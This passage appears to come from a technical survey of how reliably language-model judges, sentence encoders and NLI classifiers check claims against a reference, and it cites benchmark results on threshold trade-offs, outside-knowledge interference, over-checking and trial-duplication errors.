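Raising the confidence threshold for a decided verdict usually makes those verdicts more accurate but leaves more claims undecided. Researchers show this trade-off by lowering the threshold step by step and plotting the accuracy of the decided verdicts against the share of claims decided. Changing the threshold moves a judge along its curve. A better judge has a higher curve, which means its verdicts are more accurate when it decides the same share of claims.

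Xu's results give several points on such a plot. A panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini voted on 285 claims. The gold label was true or false for 100 of them, and the rest were open. In the last row, Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks each part of the claim in a separate call, and the system blocks a verdict of true or false if the evidence on any part conflicts.

| Method | Decided | Correct | Accuracy of decided verdicts |
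|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels, none for conflict | 241 | 95 | 39% |
| Four labels | 113 | 78 | 69% |
| Four labels, mean confidence at least 0.90 | 82 | 65 | 79% |
| The same with the check for conflict | 66 | 56 | 85% |

The last method is the most accurate, but it settled only 56 of the 100 claims that the evidence can settle, while the three-label panel settled 95. The panel's accuracy is low because it also decided most of the open claims. At most 100 of its 241 decided verdicts could have been correct, so its accuracy couldn't have exceeded 41%.

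The confidence threshold removed 18 wrong verdicts and 13 correct ones. With the costs above, and with the withheld verdicts counted as *inconclusive*, removing the wrong verdicts lowers the total cost by at least 54, and removing the correct ones raises it by 13. But the threshold couldn't cleanly separate wrong verdicts from correct ones. The four-label panel's mean confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly picked a side on conflicting evidence and 0.93 when it decided correctly.

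The check for conflict seems to raise accuracy from 79% to 85%, but the system also decides fewer claims. When Xu kept the check and lowered the confidence threshold to 0.85, the system decided 80 claims and got 80% of them right. That is almost the same as without the check, when it decided 82 claims and got 79% right, so most of the apparent gain came from deciding fewer claims.

A paper that reports the accuracy of decided verdicts should therefore also report the share of claims decided. On accuracy alone, the 27B Qwen judge from the previous section would seem better than the 9B one, although it decided far fewer claims. A table of verdicts against gold labels also shows whether the judge was right to leave the other claims open, which the two figures don't, and it lets readers decide for themselves how much each kind of error matters.

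For the two invented judges from the first section, the costs used here give these totals over 100 claims.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all claims | 86% | 84% |
| Share decided | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy of decided verdicts | 86% | 95% |
| True and false confused, at 5 each | 4 × 5 = 20 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Open claims decided, at 3 each | 10 × 3 = 30 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Needless *inconclusive*, at 1 each | 0 | 12 × 1 = 12 |
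| Total cost | 50 | 28 |

Judge B has the lower penalty despite its lower overall accuracy. Judge A would be the better choice only if the penalty for a needless *inconclusive* were above about 2.8.

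## Outside knowledge and misread evidence

A judge can return the wrong verdict even when the reference is clear and the prompt defines the labels well. It may answer from what it learned in training, or accept evidence that concerns a slightly different group, period or quantity. It may also check so many details that one unfounded doubt determines the verdict.

### When the reference contradicts what the judge learned

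Ordinary test sets rarely show whether a judge follows its reference, because the reference usually agrees with the judge's outside knowledge. To make the two disagree, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, took questions with short reference answers and replaced each reference with a wrong one. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced "Shere Khan" with "Bing Russell", the name of an actor. GPT-4o then wrote a full-sentence answer to match each original and replacement reference. When the reference is "Bing Russell", a judge that follows it should accept the answer that names Russell and reject the one that names Shere Khan.

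Thirteen judges labelled the answers *correct* or *incorrect*. The table gives their percentage error rates when the new reference was a random answer of the same type (a person for a person, a number for a number). The questions cover general knowledge in NQ-Open and science in SciQ.

| Judge | Rejected an answer that matched the reference, NQ-Open | The same, SciQ | Accepted the real-world answer against the reference, NQ-Open | The same, SciQ |
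|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 86.0 | 8.3 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7 | 67.9 | 8.2 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7 | 69.7 | 25.9 | 57.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 25.1 | 52.9 | 35.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 49.4 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 1.8 | 5.6 | 16.4 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 8.2 |

With the original references, GPT-4o rejected only 5.5% of the answers that matched them on NQ-Open, so it could do the task. It erred mostly by rejecting answers it took to be false. On SciQ, Qwen 2.5 72B more often made the opposite error, accepting 77% of the real-world answers even though the reference gave a different one.

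Further tests suggest that outside knowledge causes the errors. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, the judge was about as accurate as with the original reference. Judges made more errors when the new reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. They made fewer errors on facts that change quickly, which models probably learn less firmly in training.

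The paper concludes that the problem persists in more capable models. That holds for size, since Qwen 2.5 32B lost 30 points of accuracy on NQ-Open and the 7B version lost 24. Reasoning models seem to be much less affected, although they still accept some real-world answers that the reference contradicts. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B lost 7 points on NQ-Open, compared with 29 for the ordinary version.

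Random replacements also exaggerate the danger, because few real references contain anything as odd as Bing Russell in *The Jungle Book*. In a second test, GPT-5 wrote wrong but plausible references, for example that Iceland is made up of glaciers rather than volcanoes. Llama 3.3 70B rejected only 1.6% of the answers that matched these references on NQ-Open, but GPT-4o still rejected 29% on NQ-Open and 40% on SciQ.

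Longer passages may be harder to follow than one-line references. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) told models to answer multiple-choice questions from a passage alone and ignore what they knew. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its knowledge than when the two agreed. One such passage attributed the grooves on a moon of Mars to an alien dance party. GPT-5.2 was answering questions, not judging answers, so the result doesn't contradict GPT-5's good scores as a judge. But it suggests that good scores on one-line references may not carry over to documents.

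Sun and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's judgements with those of human annotators on 50 free-text answers. Kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the annotators, and 0.90 among the annotators. In one disagreement, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the correct answer was yes. The answer under test repeated a passage that recommended motor oil, including its statement that most toothaches can be treated at home. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

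### How far instructions help

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge to use only the reference. Lee and colleagues tested this and three other prompting methods on GPT-4o. For three of the four methods, the table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-4o lost when the team replaced the references.

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
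| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Use only the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with replaced references | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |

Across all four datasets, the instruction removed 30% to 40% of the loss from random replacements but only 5% to 14% of the loss from plausible ones. It is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but it didn't make GPT-4o reliable. Nobody has published the same comparison for GPT-5, which had little room to improve.

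Written reasoning helped with plausible replacements and hurt with random ones on three of the four datasets. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had used outside knowledge to overrule the reference. In the Mowgli example, it wrote that "the reference entity is incorrect" and rejected the matching answer. Users who save the judge's reasoning can search it for such remarks.

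Repeating the reference may help too. In tests by Sun and colleagues, models followed a passage more closely when the prompt contained it several times, which worked about as well as adding an explanation of why the passage was right. They did not test this with models acting as judges. They also warn that models that follow their context more readily may be easier to hijack with instructions hidden in a document.

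Outside knowledge can also affect how a judge interprets words. Most people take "some patients had headaches" to mean that others did not, and an entailment judge should normally read it that way too. But a contract or technical standard may define "some" as "at least one, possibly all", which makes the usual reading wrong. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) built the PaCE benchmark around contexts that require the literal reading. Zhang cites it as evidence that models can overlook their context, and reports that models tended to use the familiar reading and that an explicit instruction to read strictly literally changed the outcome.

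Anyone judging claims against such documents should therefore include the definitions in the reference and instruct the judge to follow them over ordinary usage. A pair of prompts will show whether it does. With the ordinary reference, the claim "some patients had no headaches" is true. If the reference also includes the definition "'some' means at least one, possibly all", the claim "not every patient had headaches" should become inconclusive.

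### Testing a judge with a changed reference

The replacement test needs only a few dozen facts. The tester first asks the judge each question without a reference and keeps the facts it gets right, since a changed reference creates no conflict if the judge couldn't give the original answer. The tester then writes a short, correct reference for each fact, a second version with a plausible error, and a third that leaves the fact out. Here is the set for the capital of Australia.

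| The reference gives the capital as | Claim | Right verdict | Verdict from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra is the capital | True | True |
| Canberra | Sydney is the capital | False | False |
| Sydney | Sydney is the capital | True | False |
| Sydney | Canberra is the capital | False | True |
| Not stated | Canberra is the capital | Inconclusive | True |

A judge that ignores the reference gets the first two rows right, so only the last three are informative. Those three should be reported separately, because a judge can wrongly reject claims that match the reference without wrongly accepting claims that match only its training data, as GPT-4o mostly did. The prompt's exception for everyday knowledge doesn't change the correct answers, because it lets the judge use that knowledge to interpret the reference, but not to contradict it or add a missing fact that the claim depends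 on.

If the reference says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a sound judge labels the claim "Sydney is the capital" true. If the prompt has a field for comments, the judge also notes there that the reference seems to be wrong, so the user gets both the verdict and a warning. Without that field, the judge can flag the possible error only by giving the wrong label.

Swapping references between test items is quicker but easier to get wrong. When Zhang paired each answer with another example's reference, 34% to 50% of the verdicts changed on ASQA and at most 5% on TruthfulQA. A judge that relied on the reference should have changed nearly all its ASQA verdicts and about half its TruthfulQA verdicts, since half the TruthfulQA answers were already unsupported. The TruthfulQA verdicts therefore seem to have come from memory.

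A more mundane explanation is possible. Each question appears in two rows with the same reference, one with a good answer and one with a bad one. If the swap took the reference from the next row, the good answers would have kept their own reference, and a perfect judge would have changed 50% of its ASQA verdicts and none on TruthfulQA. The actual results were close to this. Anyone running this test should check that the new reference belongs to a different question.

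### Evidence that is relevant but does not fit the claim

A passage can address the same subject as a claim but be too weak to support it. "Relapse fell in the treated group" supports "relapse fell among treated patients" but not "the treatment prevents relapse". A judge that checks only for a shared topic will accept both claims.

*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) describes ForceBench, a test that keeps the evidence fixed and makes one local change that strengthens the claim, so a judge should find less support. With an ordinary prompt about support, judges failed on 47.2% of 198 pairs, while simple measures of word overlap failed on 33% to 36%. Explicitly asking judges whether the evidence was strong enough for the claim lowered their failure rate to 24.5%.

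A current model can do better when the text differs from the claim in population or result. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave models a medical claim with some initial evidence and then added a passage. For a claim about the cancer drug olaparib as maintenance after first treatment, the added passage reported good results after a relapse. GPT-5.5 correctly disregarded such passages in all 15 calls, five for each of three claims. It also recognised opposing results in all 15 calls on three other claims, such as a finding that high yearly doses of vitamin D led to more falls instead of fewer. However, six carefully selected claims can't establish a low error rate.

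### Several reports of one trial

GPT-5.5 did much worse when the added passage came from the same trial as the initial evidence. One clinical trial often produces several papers, which can each add detail but don't count as independent confirmation. For the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, the initial evidence was the main report of a trial called STRIVE. Krishna and colleagues then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

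GPT-5.5 was asked two questions in separate calls. In one, it was shown both additions and asked which came from an independent study. In the other, it was shown the evidence with one addition and asked for an overall judgement, including whether the addition was independent corroboration. It identified the independent study in all 10 calls for each of three drugs. But in the overall judgement, it marked the later report of the same trial as independent corroboration in all five calls for each drug. It treated exact copies and empty additions correctly in all 45 calls, so plain repetition did not mislead it.

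Krishna and colleagues then gave the models study identifiers and told them to combine the evidence by trial. On two further claims, GPT-5.5 had made the error in four out of five calls, but with these changes it made none and still gave credit to the independent trials. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, still made the error in every call. Because the identifiers and the instruction were added together, the result doesn't show which of them helped GPT-5.5.

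This error often doesn't change an entailment verdict. If one good report supports the claim about erenumab, the claim is true whether or not the second report is independent. The error matters when the claim itself counts studies ("two trials found fewer migraines"), or when a system raises its confidence with each supporting passage. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Naphade (2026) in which paraphrases of the same support persuaded models more than distinct documents did, so the problem isn't confined to medicine.

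A researcher can test whether a judge counts two reports of one study as independent evidence by asking it to check the claim "two independent studies found this". The judge is given a supporting report, first with a second report of the same study and then with a report of a different study instead. It should accept the claim only in the second case. In the first, it should answer *false* if the two reports are all the evidence the claim refers to, or *inconclusive* if there may be more. The simplest precaution is to group documents by study before giving them to the judge, using trial registration numbers where they exist. News stories copied from one agency report should also be grouped together.

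### Numbers, negation, dates and inference

Few studies give separate error rates for each kind of content, and those that do use different measures. *NumPert* (2025) tested how well models fact-check claims whose numbers have been altered, and found all the models highly vulnerable to these changes. In one example, a model correctly accepts a claim, then still accepts it after a changed number makes it false.

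The clearest evidence on inference comes from the Japanese test by 政野 and colleagues, in which GPT-4o scored far lower on inferred support and inferred contradiction than on full support and full contradiction.

The evidence on negation and dates is less direct. Allen and colleagues found that GPT models often both verified and refuted the same statement when given no reference text. On dates, Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Wallat and colleagues (2026) in which larger models could describe a relevant difference in time but didn't consistently apply it in their final answers. GPT-5.5 also didn't consistently apply what it recognised in the migraine trials.

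Because so few rates have been published, users are better off measuring their own. One way is to take a claim that the judge correctly accepts and change one thing at a time. These examples use the invented trial of 412 adults at nine hospitals, in which relapse fell in the treated group.

| Change | Claim | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | The trial enrolled 412 adults | True |
| Number | The trial enrolled 421 adults | False |
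| Negation | Relapse did not fall in the treated group | False |
| Date | The trial enrolled 412 adults in 2019 | Inconclusive |
| Group | Relapse fell in the control group | Inconclusive |
| Calculation | The hospitals enrolled more than 45 adults each on average | True |

Testing fifty claims for each kind of change gives a rough error rate for each. The results should include which wrong label the judge chose, because this helps identify the mistake. A judge that calls the date claim true has overlooked a detail, while one that calls it false has treated missing information as a contradiction. If most errors involve calculation, a program can do the arithmetic and pass the result to the judge.

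### Over-checking

Instead of overlooking a mismatch, a model may flag one that doesn't matter. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, asked models to label news and social media claims *real* or *fake*. These are the models' percentage accuracies on three of the four test sets.

| Model | PolitiFact++ | MultiDis | EUDisinfo |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 57.1 | 65.7 | 64.8 |
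| Qwen3-32B | 87.0 | 86.6 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.5 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 89.2 | 89.1 | 78.9 |

Two-thirds of the PolitiFact++ claims are real, so a model that always answered *real* would have scored higher than gpt-oss-120b. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models listed more checks than ordinary ones and called more claims fake. They attribute this to the models' tendency to label a whole claim fake if any one check suggests it is.

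A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a claim is sound, each check wrongly raises a doubt with probability e, and one doubt is enough to reject the claim. If the checks are independent, the claim survives n of them with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each check wrongly rejects a sound claim 5% of the time, the claim passes all of five checks 77% of the time and all of fifteen checks 46% of the time. More checking therefore lowers accuracy on sound claims.

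The tendency can also spread through training data. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on explanations by gpt-oss-120b, keeping only those that ended in the right label. The model scored 57% on PolitiFact++, while the same model trained on Qwen3-32B's explanations scored 83%.

None of this proves that entailment judges over-check. The models had no reference text and only two labels, so a reasoning model may have called recent news fake because it had no information about the events. Wang and colleagues also didn't vary the number of checks within a single model. But the mechanism is plausible for a judge that must label a claim false if any part of it is false. The Tribunal in Pavlíček and colleagues' study made a similar error when it abstained on Kenya's tourism figures because the claim named no period. With three labels, over-checking would probably produce needless *inconclusive*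 verdicts as well as wrong *false* ones. Switching to a reasoning model could therefore make a judge both more faithful to its reference and too strict.

Claims that restate the reference in other words make a good test, because every verdict other than *true* is an error. Zhang's judges accepted 94% to 100% of exact copies, so those are too easy. The restatements should range from one part to five or six, so that the user can compare the acceptance rate with the number of checks in the judge's reasoning. If the judge accepts longer claims less often, splitting them will show whether it rejects a particular part or accepts each part alone and rejects them only when combined.

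A good judge lists the parts of the claim before looking for problems, then checks only those parts. Doubts about the author's motives, the claim's tone or details the claim never mentions shouldn't affect the verdict.

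## Sentence encoders and small trained classifiers compared with language model judges

Running a language model on every claim is slow and can be expensive, so some systems use smaller models. A sentence encoder turns the claim and the reference into separate vectors and measures how close they are. An NLI classifier reads both texts together and returns a label. Encoders are good at finding relevant text but poor at deciding whether it supports a claim. Classifiers match language models on some kinds of text and fail badly on others.

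### How a sentence encoder scores a claim

1. The encoder turns the reference into a vector u, a list of several hundred numbers.
2. It turns the claim into a vector v of the same length.
3. A program computes the cosine of the angle between them:

   cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

4. The program accepts the claim if the cosine reaches a chosen threshold.

Here u · v is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. For example, the two-number vectors u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) have a cosine of 24 / (5 × 5), or 0.96. The maximum is 1, for vectors that point in the same direction. If the reference has several passages, the program usually encodes each one and keeps the highest cosine.

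The formula gives the same result if u and v are swapped, so a similarity score can't show which text supports the other. If a test set contains pairs of texts in both orders, and the first text supports the second in only one of them, the program will accept both orders or reject both, whatever the threshold. Every encoder would therefore score 50%.

Contradictory sentences are a bigger problem in practice, because they usually share most of their words. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, attributes this problem to how developers train encoders. Training moves the vectors of related texts closer together, whether or not the texts are true. "Canberra" and "Sydney" are the same kind of answer to the question "What is the capital of Australia?", so Marín expects an encoder to give them similar vectors. Marín calls this a working hypothesis, since nobody has proved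 it for encoders in general.

If two claims have similar vectors, no reference can give them very different scores. For vectors a, b and r of length 1,

|r · a − r · b| ≤ ‖a − b‖ = √(2 − 2 cos(a, b)).

If "two patients died" and "no patients died" have a cosine similarity of 0.98, their cosine scores against any reference differ by at most √0.04, or 0.2, and usually by less.

Labelling high cosine values *true*, low values *false* and middle values *inconclusive* does not work. The table shows why, using the invented trial at nine hospitals in which nobody died. The last column gives expected similarities, not measured ones.

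| Claim | Right verdict | Expected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody died in the trial at nine hospitals | True | High |
| Two patients died in the trial at nine hospitals | False | High |
| The trial at nine hospitals took place in Germany | Inconclusive | High |
| Penguins live in Antarctica | Inconclusive | Low |

A low cosine similarity suggests that the reference is about something other than the claim, in which case the claim is inconclusive, not false. A middling similarity suggests that their subjects partly overlap, and any of the three labels could be right.

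### False alarms on realistic errors

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, measured how well similarity separates faithful answers from unsupported ones. The main score was the average of three numbers, each higher when an answer looks less faithful. Two of them are

encoder score = 1 − max_d cos(answer, d),

NLI score = 1 − min_s max_d P(d entails s),

where d runs over the retrieved documents and s over the sentences of the answer. The NLI score therefore depends on the answer's least supported sentence. The third number is the share of the answer's content words that have no similar word in the documents.

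Sinha then set a threshold for each dataset so that the score would flag about 95% of the unsupported answers, and counted how many faithful answers it also flagged.

| Dataset | Unsupported answers flagged | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval, with wrong answers written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth, with answers from six models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
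| WikiBio, with biographies written by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

The swapped answers were easy because they belonged to other questions. Their average score was 0.493, compared with 0.110 for faithful answers, and the two groups didn't overlap. On HaluEval the averages were 0.332 and 0.302. Some of ChatGPT's wrong answers were so close to their documents that the threshold had to drop to 0.060 to catch 95% of them, and every faithful answer scored above that. A developer who tested only on swapped answers would have thought the detector nearly perfect. (The WikiBio figure is weak, since 92% of its 238 texts contain errors and fewer than 20 are faithful.)

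Sinha also ran other methods on HaluEval.

| Method | Unsupported answers flagged | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BGE, a small sentence encoder | 94.3% | 100% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% |
| A reranker that reads both texts together | 94.9% | 99% |
| Two NLI classifiers combined | 93.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini as a judge | 67.0% | 7% |

A larger encoder didn't help. The judge flagged far fewer faithful answers but missed a third of the unsupported ones, so its row can't be compared directly with the others. To match the judge's catch rate, Sinha lowered the mixed score's to 67% and estimated that it would still flag about 78% of faithful answers. Flagging 67% of all answers at random would have done better, because it would catch the same share of unsupported answers while flagging only 67% of faithful ones.

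The judge's advantage is therefore real, but the test doesn't show how many false alarms the judge would raise if it had to catch 95%, because it replied with a single word, which leaves no threshold to adjust. The prompt was also very short, with no definitions and no room for reasoning, so the judge might catch more with a better one. The test covered only about 100 answers of each kind.

Sinha's conclusion that similarity and NLI scores both fail on realistic errors is too broad for NLI. One classifier alone flagged every faithful answer, but the combined pair left 43% of them unflagged while catching 93% of the errors, which is much better than chance. Sinha also expects detection by similarity to get harder as models improve, but the RAGTruth results don't show this trend. The false alarm rates were 89% for answers from OpenAI's models, 86% for Llama 2 and 88% for Mistral.

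### Why cosine scored 0.941 on the same benchmark

Marín also tested cosine on HaluEval and got an AUROC of 0.941, which seems incompatible with flagging every faithful answer. The two papers differ in the measure, the score and apparently the data.

AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, while Sinha reports performance at one demanding threshold. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.941 would put their centres 2.21 standard deviations apart. Catching 95% of the wrong answers would then also flag 29% of the right ones.

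Less regular scores can flag many more right answers. Suppose 94.5% of wrong answers look more suspicious than every right answer, and the other 5.5% look less suspicious than any of the right ones. The AUROC is 0.945, but a threshold that catches 95% of the wrong answers also flags every right answer. So the two headline figures could in principle describe the same set of scores.

Sinha's further results rule this out for the mixed score. When it caught 80.6% of the wrong answers, it still flagged 90.2% of the right ones, and when it caught 90.6%, it flagged 99.5%. AUROC equals the area under the curve that plots the share of wrong answers caught against the share of right answers flagged. A curve through these points can enclose at most

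0.902 × 0.806 + 0.093 × 0.906 + 0.005 × 0.943 ≈ 0.82.

Sinha gives only one threshold for the encoder alone, so this bound doesn't apply to it. But an encoder with an AUROC near 0.94 would need the very odd distribution just described.

More importantly, Sinha takes the cosine between the answer and the document, while Marín takes it between the answer and the question. Marín's cosine doesn't use the document, so it can't detect when an answer conflicts with it, though it can detect differences in wording between right and wrong answers. Marín also tested a ratio that does use the document, dividing the answer's angle to the question by its angle to the document. With the same encoder, this ratio scored 0.824, well below the plain cosine.

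The right and wrong answers in Marín's HaluEval sample were very different, with an average cosine similarity of 0.10 when measured with all-mpnet-base-v2, a common encoder. Marín's explanation is that a model told to write a false answer leaves traces of the instruction in the text. An average this low would also fit answers taken from different questions, and in that respect Marín's pairs resemble Sinha's swapped answers more than Sinha's HaluEval answers. Sinha doesn't specify which of HaluEval's tasks the test used, so the two samples may not match.

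To get more natural errors, Marín had one person answer 212 questions from memory without knowing the answers. These wrong answers were much closer to the right ones, with an average cosine of 0.77 using the same encoder. Marín then counted how often the right answer was closer to the question than the wrong one, which would happen half the time by chance. Across four encoders, the rate was 88% to 97% on HaluEval and 69% to 78% on the human errors.

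Detection also depended on the kind of mistake. One wrong answer kept the vocabulary and form of a correct one but described SQL's GROUP BY command as a way to split work between machines. Another brought in words from a different part of biology by describing the gene editor CRISPR as a tool that corrects protein folding. The detection rate was 57% in subjects where answers follow a template, such as code, and 88% in subjects that call for factual explanation.

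On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are popular misconceptions, cosine similarity between the question and the answer had an AUROC of 0.365. The false answers were usually closer to the question than the true ones. Treating lower similarity as the sign of a true answer would raise the AUROC to 0.635 but make the method fail on HaluEval, so no single rule works for both datasets. An NLI classifier did even worse on TruthfulQA, at 0.311, but it too received only the question and the answer, so its score gives little evidence of how well a classifier checks a claim against a reference.

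### Similarity to a correct answer

A system can compare a new answer with a good answer that people have already written, instead of with a document. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, had the data to test this on a large scale. Their NameRank score measures how many of 36 language models can give correct information about a person, tool or other named thing. Each model wrote short descriptions of 4,685 named things. A judge built on Gemini 3 Flash Preview passed a description if it contained at least one specific, correct fact that the question hadn't revealed.

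Excluding refusals, the average cosine similarity to a correct description was 0.88 for the 84,518 responses that passed and 0.80 for the 43,831 that failed. Li and Shi found that the two groups overlap too much for any threshold to separate them. An invented biography of a computer scientist is still close to the real one if it gets the field right.

The judge supplied the labels, so this test can't show that the judge was right. Li and Shi had two other models re-mark 538 of the responses. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original judge on 94% of them, and GPT-5.1, which was stricter, agreed on 84%. The comparison also puts the encoder at a slight disadvantage, because a response could pass with one correct fact even if the rest had little in common with the correct description, whereas cosine similarity reflects the whole text.

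Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) report a still worse result in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*. On 5,000 answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, cosine similarity with the correct answer had an AUROC of 0.41. The score may have fallen below chance because some questions have no answer in the passage, which leaves no correct answer for a proper refusal to resemble. One of the dataset's labels nevertheless counts an answer as grounded if its cosine similarity with a correct answer is at least 0.72.

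### Classifiers that read both texts together

An NLI classifier receives the reference and the claim as one input, separated by a marker. Each word of the claim can affect how the model represents each word of the reference, so it can treat "nobody died" as contradicting "two patients died". The classifier returns three probabilities that add up to 1, for *entailment*, *contradiction* and *neutral* (the reference neither supports nor contradicts the claim). Its answer can change if the two texts are swapped.

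Reading both texts together makes a correct verdict possible, but the classifier still has to be trained to recognise support. The reranker in Sinha's test also reads both texts together, and it flagged 99% of the faithful answers. Developers train rerankers to recognise relevant passages, and a passage can be just as relevant to a claim it contradicts as to one it supports.

*MiniCheck* shows how much the training examples matter. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only when combined, then wrote a document containing all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. The researchers made further examples by removing sentences from real articles. They trained the largest version, with 770 million parameters, on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from ANLI, the NLI dataset mentioned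 earlier.

This version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. The same base model trained only on 163,000 ANLI examples reached 61.4%. Although the averages for *MiniCheck* and GPT-4 are close, there are some large differences between datasets. *MiniCheck*'s rank among checkers later changed when researchers corrected the labels.

| Dataset | MiniCheck | GPT-4 | Same base model, ANLI only |
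|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines' answers (ClaimVerify) | 74.6% | 67.6% | 58.3% |
| Wikipedia claims and their sources (WiCE) | 72.2% | 80.4% | 67.0% |
| CNN news summaries | 69.9% | 66.7% | 51.2% |
| Questions from experts (ExpertQA) | 59.0% | 59.2% | 52.2% |
| Average of ten datasets | 74.7% | 75.3% | 61.4% |

GPT-4 is now an old model. The three judges that Kumar and colleagues tested on 1,100 claims from the same collection scored 77.5% to 79.5%, a modest lead over MiniCheck, which can run on one graphics card. But MiniCheck doesn't explain its verdicts, so a user who wants to know which part of a claim failed has to split the claim and check each part.

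### Can the passage answer the question?

In *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) trained small encoders such as RoBERTa for a related task: predicting whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. These encoders process the question and passage together, as NLI classifiers do, rather than comparing a separate vector for each.

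The table gives accuracy on four datasets. SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA pair questions with passages that may not answer them, while TREC-COVID and Touché come from document search. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations per check.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | NewsQA | TREC-COVID | Touché | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained | 90.2% | 88.5% | 75.7% | 79.2% | 1.1 × 10¹² |
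| ModernBERT-base, trained | 86.4% | 89.2% | 75.9% | 81.3% | 5.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 91.1% | 92.3% | 75.5% | 86.1% | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 81.9% | 79.4% | 73.8% | 75.4% | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 95.5% | 98.1% | 76.1% | 84.9% | – |

The trained encoders beat the prompted Llama model on all four datasets. How close they come to GPT-4o depends on the dataset. On TREC-COVID, RoBERTa-large is within half a point of GPT-4o. On NewsQA, it gets 11.5% of items wrong, about six times GPT-4o's error rate of 1.9%.

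Abbes and colleagues say that encoders use up to 1,000 times less computation than language models. The difference is much smaller for the models whose computation they list. RoBERTa-large needs about a fifteenth of the operations of Llama 3.1 8B, and ModernBERT-base needs about a thirtieth. The difference could plausibly be larger for GPT-4o, but OpenAI hasn't published that model's size.

The task also differs from checking a claim. The passage about the invented trial answers the question "How many patients died?", so a perfect groundedness model would output yes whether the claim was "nobody died" or "two patients died". Such a model could still help assign the *inconclusive* label. A system could turn the claim into a question, return *inconclusive* if the model finds that the passage doesn't answer it, and otherwise have the judge choose between *true* and *false*. Abbes and colleagues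 didn't test this use. They designed the models as a filter to stop a language model from trying to answer a question when the passage doesn't contain the answer.

### Combining many small judgements

A classifier's verdict on a single pair of texts can be poor even when the overall system is good. Kumar and colleagues used a DeBERTa classifier, trained on NLI data, to check RAGTruth answers. It compared claims and source sentences in pairs and found only 64% of the errors that people had marked. Its median entailment probability was 0.986 for claims that contained an error, almost as high as the 0.995 for those that didn't.

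They then built an "entailment graph" from the same classifier's outputs. Its nodes are the task's requirements, the source's sentences and the answer's claims. Links between nodes record support, conflict, whether the answer covers a requirement and how specific a statement is. A program searches the graph for patterns that indicate an error and reports each one with the evidence for it.

| Checker, on 390 RAGTruth answers | Errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
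|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 92.7% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 91.5% | 7.5 |

The graph found about as many errors as the judge, with a quarter fewer false alarms. It did better than the judge on text written from structured data and worse on answers to questions. Kumar and colleagues ran the judge three times and kept every error it flagged in any run, which put it at a disadvantage on false alarms. Still, 5.6 false alarms in an answer with no errors is a lot for a person to check. Combining the two tools gave worse results. When the judge received the graph as text in place of the source, it found 97.9% of errors but raised 5.5 times as many false alarms as it did with the source.

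The graph did little better than chance on summaries, with a balanced accuracy of 0.522 on 200 HaluEval pairs. It flagged 96% of the bad summaries but also 92% of the good ones. Kumar and colleagues explain that summaries paraphrase their source and that the classifier treats paraphrase as unsupported. On LLM-AggreFact the graph scored 0.621, close to the MiniCheck base model trained only on ANLI. MiniCheck itself scored higher than GPT-4 on the CNN summaries, so the weakness seems to come from training on ordinary NLI data, not from using a small model.

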